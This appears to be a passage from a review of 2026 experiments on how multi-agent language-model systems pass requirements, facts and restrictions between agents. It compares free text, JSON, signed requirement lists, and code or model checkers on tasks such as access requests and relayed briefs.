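The request also stated that the team would prefer to have access and the VPN without a review. No permitted decision gives the team all three, because access requires a review and a review rules out the VPN. The request mixed these sentences with irrelevant ones and a withdrawn rule.

Chen and colleagues compared three forms of handoff in a system where only the orchestrator read the request. The orchestrator wrote the handoff for two workers, which proposed values for different settings, and for a merger agent, which made the final decision. In free text, the orchestrator stated the requirements and preferences in prose. In JSON, it put each requirement in a separate entry but still described it in words. For the signed list, it copied each requirement word for word and added a predicate. Ordinary software then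 dropped any entry whose quotation was not in the request and signed the list so that receivers could detect later changes.

Code also tested the merger's decision against every predicate on the signed list. If the decision failed, the merger had one chance to correct it, and if the corrected decision also failed, the system took no action. The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba, on 48 tasks. It includes two further arrangements, one with a language model as the checker and one with a perfect list that the researchers supplied.

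| Handoff | Check | Met every requirement | Broke a requirement | No decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free text | None | 37.5% | 62.5% | 0% |
| JSON | None | 43.8% | 56.2% | 0% |
| JSON | Language model | 35.4% | 18.8% | 45.8% |
| Signed list | Code | 43.8% | 14.6% | 41.7% |
| Perfect signed list | Code | 60.4% | 0% | 39.6% |

Free text and JSON differ by only three tasks. When another model shortened the handoffs to at most 120 words before delivery, the share of free-text decisions that broke a requirement rose to 75.0%. The rates for JSON and the signed list did not change.

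The check made a much bigger difference, by stopping bad decisions rather than producing more good ones. The signed list and JSON each led to 21 correct decisions. JSON also led to 27 decisions that broke a requirement, while the signed list led to 7 and left 20 tasks without a decision. An unsigned version of the list did as well on broken requirements, so the gain came from the check, not the signature. In the unsigned runs, 64.6% of the merger's first decisions broke a requirement, which suggests that a more exact list did little to help it decide.

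Whether this is a good trade depends on how much trouble a refusal causes. A person can review a stalled access request and settle it, but may not find out about access that the system wrongly granted.

#### Code against a language model as the checker

Chen and colleagues also had a language model judge the same decisions as the code, using the same information. Of 61 first decisions that broke a requirement, the code flagged 48 (78.7%) and the model flagged 36 (59.0%). All 61 came from runs that tested deliberate tampering, so the rates could differ for ordinary misreadings.

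The code's false-alarm rate was also 42.9 percentage points lower than the model's on 28 correct first decisions from ordinary runs. An unsigned list with the code check used about 22% more tokens than plain JSON, while JSON with a model as the checker used 52% more. However, Chen and colleagues tried only one prompt for the checking model, and a stronger model or a better prompt might narrow the gap.

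#### The errors that remained

With the perfect list, no decision broke a requirement. This follows from the design, because the code blocks every decision that breaks a rule on the list, and the list contained exactly the rules used for scoring. The result still shows that the 14.6% of decisions that broke a requirement and passed the check did so because the orchestrator had extracted the requirements wrongly.

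Its most common mistake was to record a preference as a requirement, which accounted for 54 of the 139 entries that it wrote for the ordinary runs and that the software kept. The simulated office workers had made the opposite mistake, weakening requirements into possibilities. In the example, if the orchestrator listed both the administrator access and the VPN as mandatory, every decision would fail the check, and the system would refuse a request that it could have completed. The word-for-word quotations don't prevent this, because an entry can quote a sentence accurately and still treat a preference as a requirement.

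The check was less useful for two other small models, which rarely broke a requirement with plain JSON. Each row covers 36 tasks.

| Model | Handoff | Met every requirement | Broke a requirement | No decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b (OpenAI) | JSON, no check | 97.2% | 2.8% | 0% |
| | Signed list, checked by code | 63.9% | 11.1% | 25.0% |
| gemma-4-12b (Google) | JSON, no check | 91.7% | 8.3% | 0% |
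| | Signed list, checked by code | 77.8% | 16.7% | 5.6% |

With the signed list, each model broke three more requirements. That is too few to prove that the list did harm, though Chen and colleagues attribute the increase to the code enforcing requirements that the orchestrator had extracted wrongly. The loss of completed tasks is clearer, with gpt-oss-20b falling from 35 correct decisions to 23. It produced no usable list in 8 of its 36 tasks. In 3 of those, the software couldn't parse its output, which better software might fix. Chen and colleagues did not test the strongest models.

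Chen and colleagues then looked for a way to catch extraction errors before anyone relied on the list. They used another program to search the request for words of obligation, such as "must" and "never". The program stopped if the list left out a sentence containing such a word, or if a mandatory entry quoted a sentence without one. They applied it to the runs they had already recorded.

On ordinary requests, it cut broken requirements to zero for Qwen3-8B and gemma-4-12b, and to 2.8% for gpt-oss-20b. It also refused 22 of Qwen3-8B's 48 requests (45.8%). Of those 22, 7 would otherwise have ended in a broken requirement, 11 would have ended without a decision, and 4 would have been correct. This was close to a best case, because the requests came from a generator that reused the same sentence patterns. People state requirements in many other ways, and a message such as "legal won't be happy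 if the VPN stays on" contains none of the listed words.

### Checking every handoff

A check at the end leaves the misread message in place for other agents, as the authorization check did in the simulated office. Maat, a commercial system from SynWe Group, instead tests each handoff before the next agent receives it. Elina (2026) describes how the software compares the handoff with a contract, a set of rules and limits that the customer's business has to follow. In one demonstration, a pricing agent applied a 40% discount when the contract allowed 10%. The message was well-formed and the arithmetic was right, but Maat stopped it before another agent could issue the invoice.

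Maat can catch only what its rules encode, as Elina acknowledges. If an agent writes a fluent but false explanation that breaks no rule in the contract, the handoff passes.

Elina tested Maat in 522 trials of six simulated workflows, including insurance claims and hospital triage. The agents all ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, and she planted errors in the data they relied on. The first version of her paper reported improvements in all six workflows. She withdrew that claim in September 2026, after an audit found that some scoring programs had counted any early stop as a success.

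She then read all 94 cases in which Maat had stopped the work. In 45 it had caught the planted error, and in 13 it had caught a real error that nobody had planted. In one, the agents were right to pass the case to a person. The other 35, or 37%, were false alarms on correct work. If those count as failures, the workflows did worse with Maat than without it in four of the six domains.

Several false alarms were misreadings by the checker, Maat. In eight cases, it treated legitimately empty answers, such as a patient having no known allergies, as missing information. In another, it mistook the number of transactions in each country for a tax rate. The checker also receives messages, so its designers have to settle what those messages mean for it too. Most of the other false alarms occurred because a safeguard stayed at its strictest setting after earlier trials and then overlooked information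 that the agents had supplied.

A faulty fixed rule does at least fail the same way each time, which makes it easier to find and correct. Elina later fixed the faults and reran the checks on saved outputs, but had not yet repeated the live trials. She recommends starting with a mode in which Maat records its findings and lets the work continue, so that a company can see what its contract would have blocked.

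### Requirements that code cannot test

Many requirements in free text have no predicate, which is the harder problem for this approach. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that business requirements often lack one, and they did not measure how well their approach would work without predicates. A manager might ask for a hotel "somewhere convenient" or a summary that "won't alarm the board". Code can't test either request until somebody decides what counts as convenient or alarming, and the manager may not have decided.

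Instruments could measure the push of the orbiter's thrusters, but the traveller's sentence may also be the only record of what she meant by "next Tuesday". If the checker uses a language model to turn that sentence into a date, the model may pick 13 October, as the booking agent did, and the wrong ticket will pass. Using a different model for the check helps only when the two models interpret a message differently.

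One reply is to use the traveller as the reference. Chen and colleagues suggest showing people each extracted requirement beside the sentence it came from, before the system does anything irreversible. Like the booking agent's restatement of the task, this would expose the wrong Tuesday, but it would take some of the traveller's time.

Another approach is to test the parts of the request that can be stated as conditions software can check. If the traveller's calendar shows a meeting in New York on 20 October, software can reject a ticket for 13 October without interpreting her sentence. It can also reject a second seat or a fare above her limit. Checking the calendar would not catch a booking to the wrong airport, though, if the flight to Kennedy also arrived in time for the meeting.

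## Do structured messages keep more meaning than free text?

Checking the traveller's ticket requires a correct record of what she asked for, which usually reaches the checker in a message from another agent. Supporters of typed messages expect fields to preserve more of her request, while supporters of plain language expect fields to leave out whatever the designer did not foresee. Several experiments from 2026 ran the same task with both kinds of message, and their results conflict.

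The signed-list experiment included one such comparison, between prose and JSON with no check on either. To isolate the format, Chen and colleagues began every prompt, even in the free-text runs, with the same reference sheet of message schemas and a worked example. Of the 48 tasks, JSON led to correct decisions in only three more than prose did. But writers who have just read schemas may produce tidier prose than usual, which could have narrowed the gap.

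### Copying facts from agent to agent

The simplest question is whether facts survive when agents only copy them. In *Faithful, Not Corrective*, Zeng (2026) generated briefs that each contained twelve invented facts, such as a ticket's owner or the number of days until a deadline. One agent rewrote the brief in an assigned format, and then five more rewrote the message in turn. Each of the five saw only the previous version and was told to pass on everything.

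Zeng compared five message formats. Two were prose, one without any rules and one with an instruction to convey every fact and keep names, numbers and codes unchanged. The third was JSON with six fixed fields, including "people", "constraints" and "prohibitions". The other two were lines of the form "subject, relation, object" and lines that paired a name with a value. After each relay, a strong model answered twelve questions using only the message, and a program compared the answers with the original facts.

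When the strong model DeepSeek-V4-Flash also did the relaying, at least 97.3% of the facts survived all six relays in every format. Prose written under an instruction to be exact scored 100% and JSON scored 99.8%. The prose messages were 26% shorter. Zeng also had each agent analyse the brief before rewriting it. This made the messages longer but changed the final scores by at most 1.8 points.

Format mattered much more when Zeng used Qwen2.5-1.5B, a very small model from 2024. After six relays, the best and worst formats were 20.5 points apart. The table's middle columns count facts whose original wording was still in the message, which requires no judging model. The last column comes from the twelve questions.

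| Format (weak model) | Wording intact after relay 1 | Wording intact after relay 6 | Correct answers lost between relays 1 and 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prose, told to be exact | 94.7% | 81.5% | 14.5 points |
| JSON with fixed fields | 84.2% | 80.0% | 4.7 points |
| Free prose | 87.3% | 70.7% | 21.8 points |
| Subject, relation, object | 83.0% | 64.5% | 20.7 points |
| Name and value | 72.5% | 59.3% | 14.2 points |

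The weak model lost many facts as soon as it turned prose into JSON. After that, 94% of the facts in JSON that were right after the first relay were still right after the sixth, compared with 74–85% in the other formats. Subject-relation-object lines are also structured, but they lost about as much as free prose. Zeng suspects that a fixed set of fields gives each fact a stable place, although models may simply know JSON better from their training.

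Despite its steady losses, the prose with the extra instruction was still ahead of JSON after six relays, with 81.7% of answers correct against 75.4%, though that gap is within the margin of error. If the losses continued at the same rate, JSON would take the lead around the ninth or tenth relay, but Zeng did not run the chain that long.

About 99% of the weak model's JSON messages parsed, so a parser would have flagged almost none of them, even though a quarter of the facts were lost or changed.

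Zeng is an independent researcher working alone, and the briefs came from templates packed with facts, unlike most messages at work. The two models differ in maker and size, among other things, so the experiment cannot show which difference mattered. The strong model also graded its own relays, but the count of intact wording supports the main ordering, and a partial rerun with another strong model showed a similar pattern.

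### When agents struggle with the format itself

The sender of a typed message also has to pick the right message type and fill in the right fields. Kostromin, Sakhovskiy and Budennyy (2026), in *CypherMAS*, tested this with a puzzle for 25 agents. Each agent holds an encrypted text that only one other agent can decrypt. Agents may write only to their neighbours, so they have to pass the text along until it reaches the right agent, then pass the answer back. When the agents are arranged in a line or a ring, this takes about twelve steps each way.

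Kostromin and colleagues tested eleven openly available models on four network shapes. The agents sent either free text or typed messages with fields for the encrypted text, its owner and its destination. The researchers measured the share of agents that got their text back correctly decrypted. Averaged across the shapes, seven models did better with free text and four with typed messages.

Free text sometimes did much better than typed messages. With the agents in a line, Qwen3.8-27B succeeded 55% of the time with typed messages and 96% with free text. With the agents in a ring, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which copied Zeng's facts almost perfectly, scored 69% with typed messages and 99% with free text. Google's Gemma4-31B did better with typed messages, averaging about 94%, compared with 87% for free text. Most of these figures come from only three runs each, and DeepSeek's 69% had a standard deviation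 of 21 points.

Kostromin and colleagues think that weak models gained from free text on short routes because a single sentence can hold the whole routing instruction. Typed messages made errors easier to find, because software could label each message as misdirected, dropped or repeated. These labels showed, for example, that 45% of the messages GLM-5.2 sent along the line were duplicates.

These results have little bearing on semantic interface mismatch, because the agents' messages needed almost no interpretation. An encrypted string only has to arrive unchanged. The experiment shows that some models handle a typed protocol badly, which is a drawback of typed messages but not evidence about how much meaning they keep.

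#### A gain from better prompts

Bai and Shi (2026) report in *MAS-PromptBench* that prompt optimization improved scores more when the messages between agents were more structured. In prompt optimization, software repeatedly rewrites the agents' standing instructions and keeps the versions that score best. The agents solved programming problems and answered questions that required facts from several Wikipedia pages. Their messages were free prose, prose under set headings, or JSON in which some fields took a value from a fixed list. The table gives average scores before optimization and after each of two optimizers, which Bai and Shi adapted from methods for single models.

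| Message format | Before optimization | After MAS-GEPA | After MAS-MIPRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free prose | 21.1 | 22.8 | 21.3 |
| Prose under set headings | 18.6 | 21.0 | 23.4 |
| JSON | 17.9 | 22.1 | 24.1 |

JSON gained the most from both optimizers, but it also started lowest. Before optimization, it scored below free prose in six of the eight combinations of task and team arrangement and tied in the other two. After MAS-GEPA, free prose was still slightly ahead. JSON finished first only with MAS-MIPRO, where one combination rose from 28 to 48 and accounted for two-fifths of the total gain.

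The low start fits the earlier finding that a required format can harm a small model's reasoning. The agents all ran on Qwen3.5-9B with its reasoning mode switched off. Bai and Shi scored final answers, so a wrong answer could come from bad reasoning or from a misread message. In one of the four team arrangements, the agents voted on the answer without writing to each other. Excluding that arrangement, free prose still led before optimization, by about 20.8 to 18.2.

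Their results support the narrower claim that an optimizer may improve agents' instructions more easily when the agents share a fixed format. This gives developers who already plan to tune their prompts some reason to try structured messages, but the experiments did not measure how much meaning the messages preserved.

### Restrictions on how a fact may be used

A handoff has to carry limits as well as facts, as the blockers in the simulated office did. In *Facts Without Rules*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) scored the two separately, using 36 short exchanges they wrote and set in workplaces such as personnel departments and medical offices. Each exchange contained facts the next agent needed and restrictions or cautions about their use. A speaker might say that something was for the coordinator only, or that a suspected cause was unconfirmed.

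A model then turned each exchange into a handoff in one of five ways. A judging model scored every restriction as 1 if it survived intact, 0.75 if paraphrased, 0.35 if weakened and 0 if missing. Its labels matched human ones on 92 of 100 sampled items. These are the average scores for restrictions:

| How the model wrote the handoff | GPT-5-mini | DeepSeek-R1-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free text | 0.976 | 0.781 | 0.939 |
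| Free text with a short length limit | 0.916 | 0.885 | 0.894 |
| Free text, told to keep the restrictions | 0.959 | 0.949 | 0.956 |
| Template with separate sections | 0.984 | 0.949 | 0.941 |
| Typed schema | 0.938 | 0.834 | 0.847 |

Facts scored at least 0.958 in every cell. The typed schema had separate fields for facts, restrictions and background, yet it beat plain free text only with DeepSeek. With all three models, it did worse than both the sectioned template and free text with an instruction to keep the restrictions. Zeng also found that an instruction did at least as well as a schema over six relays.

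The schema scored poorly partly because paraphrased restrictions did not count as intact. With Qwen, 78% of restrictions survived intact in free text and 56% in the schema, but most of the difference was due to paraphrases, which may be harmless. The share of restrictions that were weakened or missing rose from about 1% in free text to 7% in the schema, or roughly four more out of 72. With DeepSeek, that share fell from 21% to 8%. If a faithful paraphrase counts as a success, the schema helped DeepSeek, made almost no difference to GPT-5-mini and slightly hurt Qwen.

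Wang and colleagues do not explain why the models differed. One likely reason the schema did not do better is that it gave restrictions their own field but let the model word them, so the model could soften a restriction there as easily as in a paragraph.

The models in this comparison also didn't have to leave anything out. The exchanges averaged 29 words, and handoffs in every schema format were on average at least four times as long as their sources, in tokens. Even the free-text handoffs were longer than the originals.

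#### Under a 25-word limit

Real handoffs usually shorten what came before, so Wang and colleagues also asked for a single sentence of at most 25 words. Scores for restrictions dropped to 0.690 for GPT-5-mini, 0.580 for DeepSeek and 0.557 for Qwen, while scores for facts stayed above 0.97. Between 25% and 39% of the restrictions were missing entirely. Notes about who owned a piece of information, such as "Alex told me this privately", did worst, but there were only ten of them.

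A stronger model, which Wang and colleagues describe only as a flagship, did not avoid the loss. It scored 0.526 for restrictions and 0.983 for facts under the same limit.

This is the strongest evidence in the study that agents lose restrictions faster than facts. Wang and colleagues did not try the typed schema under the 25-word limit, so the result doesn't show whether a schema would prevent the loss. The schema might have helped most under that limit, because a required field for restrictions would have taken up some of the space otherwise used for facts.

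### A wrong value in the right field

A format that preserves everything in a message also preserves its mistakes. In part of the weak-model experiment, Zeng changed one name after the third relay, for example replacing the ticket owner Felix Okafor with Hassan Petrov. The remaining three agents then relayed both the altered message and an unaltered copy.

The wrong name survived to the end of 83–100% of the chains, depending on the format, and 97% of the JSON chains. In the unaltered copies, the right name survived in 86–100% of chains. No format could have corrected the name, since nothing else in the brief implied who the owner was. The change did no detectable damage to the other eleven facts. An error in a fact that others depend on, such as a start date from which an agent calculates a deadline, might spread further.

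Wang and colleagues found the same for restrictions on sharing information. They gave an agent a set of facts, each with a field listing who was allowed to learn it, and asked the agent to write something for a particular audience. The researchers filled in the fields from the correct answers. Of 48 outputs from each model, GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek revealed a private fact in none and Qwen in 4. When the researchers reversed the meaning of the fields, the counts rose to 44, 38 and 35, about as many as with no restriction.

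Leaks rose roughly in proportion to the share of wrong labels. With 5% of the labels wrong, GPT-5-mini leaked a private fact twice and DeepSeek three times. With 30% wrong, they leaked one in 11 and 15 of the 48 outputs, respectively. These counts include only recognisable wordings of the private fact, so they may have missed vaguer hints.

An explicit restriction in ordinary words worked nearly as well as the correct typed lists. In a matched test, GPT-5-mini leaked in 2 of 48 outputs and DeepSeek in 1. In a further test, the vague phrase "use discretion" led to 35 leaks from GPT-5-mini and 24 from DeepSeek, while a direct statement that the fact was confidential led to 2 from each. For these agents, a clear and correct restriction mattered more than a typed field, so Wang and colleagues do not claim that typed lists beat explicit sentences.

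A model has to fill in the lists, and it can make mistakes. Chen and colleagues' orchestrator, for example, recorded preferences as requirements. The Mars Climate Orbiter's thruster file had the same weakness, since it gave the navigators every number exactly as SM_FORCES had written it, including the errors.

### Why the results conflict

The experiments differ in what the agents had to do with a message, which models did it, and what counted as success.

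| Study | What agents did with the content | Models | What the score measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeng | Copied all of it | One strong, one very weak | Surviving facts |
| Wang and colleagues | Summarised it | Three main models, plus a flagship in some tests | Surviving facts and restrictions, separately |
| Kostromin and colleagues | Passed on encrypted text and chose where to send it | Eleven openly available models, small to very large | Whether the text came back decrypted |
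| Bai and Shi | Answered questions and wrote programs | One small model | Correct final answers |
| Chen and colleagues | Sorted a request into requirements and preferences | Three small models | Decisions that met every requirement |

#### Copying or transforming

Zeng told every agent to pass on the complete brief. A planning agent usually reads a long conversation and passes on only what it thinks the booking agent needs, so a condition can be lost. Zeng acknowledges this limit and cites work by Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi (2026) in which the accuracy of delegated work fell from 90.7% to 22.5% over five stages. He attributes such collapses to pipelines whose stages transform the content.

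His results for strong models are therefore weak evidence about handoffs that summarise. They also cover a task that often needs no model, since software can copy a typed field unchanged. Software can copy a whole paragraph of prose too, but it cannot pick out the condition that matters. Tests that make a model rewrite the fields at every step don't measure this advantage of typed messages.

#### Weak or strong models

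Zeng tested two models, and message format made a large difference only for the weak one, so he advises choosing the format to suit the weakest model in the chain. He recommends, for short chains, prose with an instruction to be exact and, for long chains through weak models, a schema with fixed fields. He also suggests having a strong model write the first JSON message and weak ones relay it, but he has not tested this.

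A model can be strong at one of these tasks and unreliable at another. DeepSeek-V4-Flash copied facts nearly perfectly but often failed to route typed messages around a ring. Under the 25-word limit, the flagship kept the facts but lost nearly half of the score for restrictions. Zeng's copying test can therefore fairly be read as showing that strong models don't need structure, but the other studies can't.

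#### Facts or restrictions

Zeng's briefs included deadlines and prohibitions, but each was a separate, explicit statement and counted the same as a name or a number. In ordinary messages, a restriction often depends on a small word or on who is speaking, and a writer may treat it as background. An agent may notice that a name is missing and ask for it, but if the words "for the coordinator only" are lost, the agent still has a usable fact and no reason to hesitate before using it.

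A single average over facts and restrictions can hide this. Under the 25-word limit, a handoff with four facts and one restriction could score above 0.8 and still cause a leak.

A field for restrictions helps only if the sender uses it correctly and writes something unambiguous in it. Similarly, Fleming and colleagues' structured exchange did little for ambiguous questions without the list of possible readings.

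### An experiment that could settle the dispute

A fair test would have agents transform what they receive, perhaps by merging two reports, updating a plan or choosing between options, before writing to the next agent. The source documents would contain known facts, firm restrictions and preferences, as well as at least one important detail for which the schema has no field. Researchers could then measure what information is lost by using a schema, which none of the experiments above did directly.

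A test of this question would need to compare four kinds of message: free prose, prose written with an instruction to keep details and restrictions exact, fields that a model fills in at every step, and fields that a model fills in once and software then copies. All four would need the same length limit, because a schema several times as long as its source has an unfair advantage over a 25-word sentence.

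A test comparing structured messages with free text should include the strongest current models from several makers alongside small ones, and some chains should mix them. The chains tested by Zeng, by Kostromin and colleagues, and by Bai and Shi each used the same model as sender and receiver. Two copies of one model are likely to interpret messages in similar ways, so those chains probably understate the mismatches between agents from different companies. Yang and colleagues found that models misread the same messages at very different rates, which gives some reason to expect this.

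The researchers would score the final action and also score every message against the source, since an action can be right by luck. They would also count unnecessary refusals, which were much of the drawback of Chen and colleagues' signed list.

Such a test would have to be much larger than the existing ones. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference as small as the one Chen and colleagues measured between free text and JSON (37.5% against 43.8%) at the usual 5% significance level, the standard formula for comparing two proportions gives

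*n* ≈ 7.84 × (0.375 × 0.625 + 0.438 × 0.562) ÷ 0.0625² ≈ 960

tasks for each format, twenty times as many as they ran. Giving every format the same tasks, as they did, would probably reduce the number, but 48 would still be too few.

If fields that a model fills in kept more restrictions than exact prose of the same length, the typed-message view would be right that structure itself helps preserve meaning. If both kept equally many, the case for schemas would rest on what software can do with a completed field, such as copying it unchanged or blocking an action that violates the restriction it contains.
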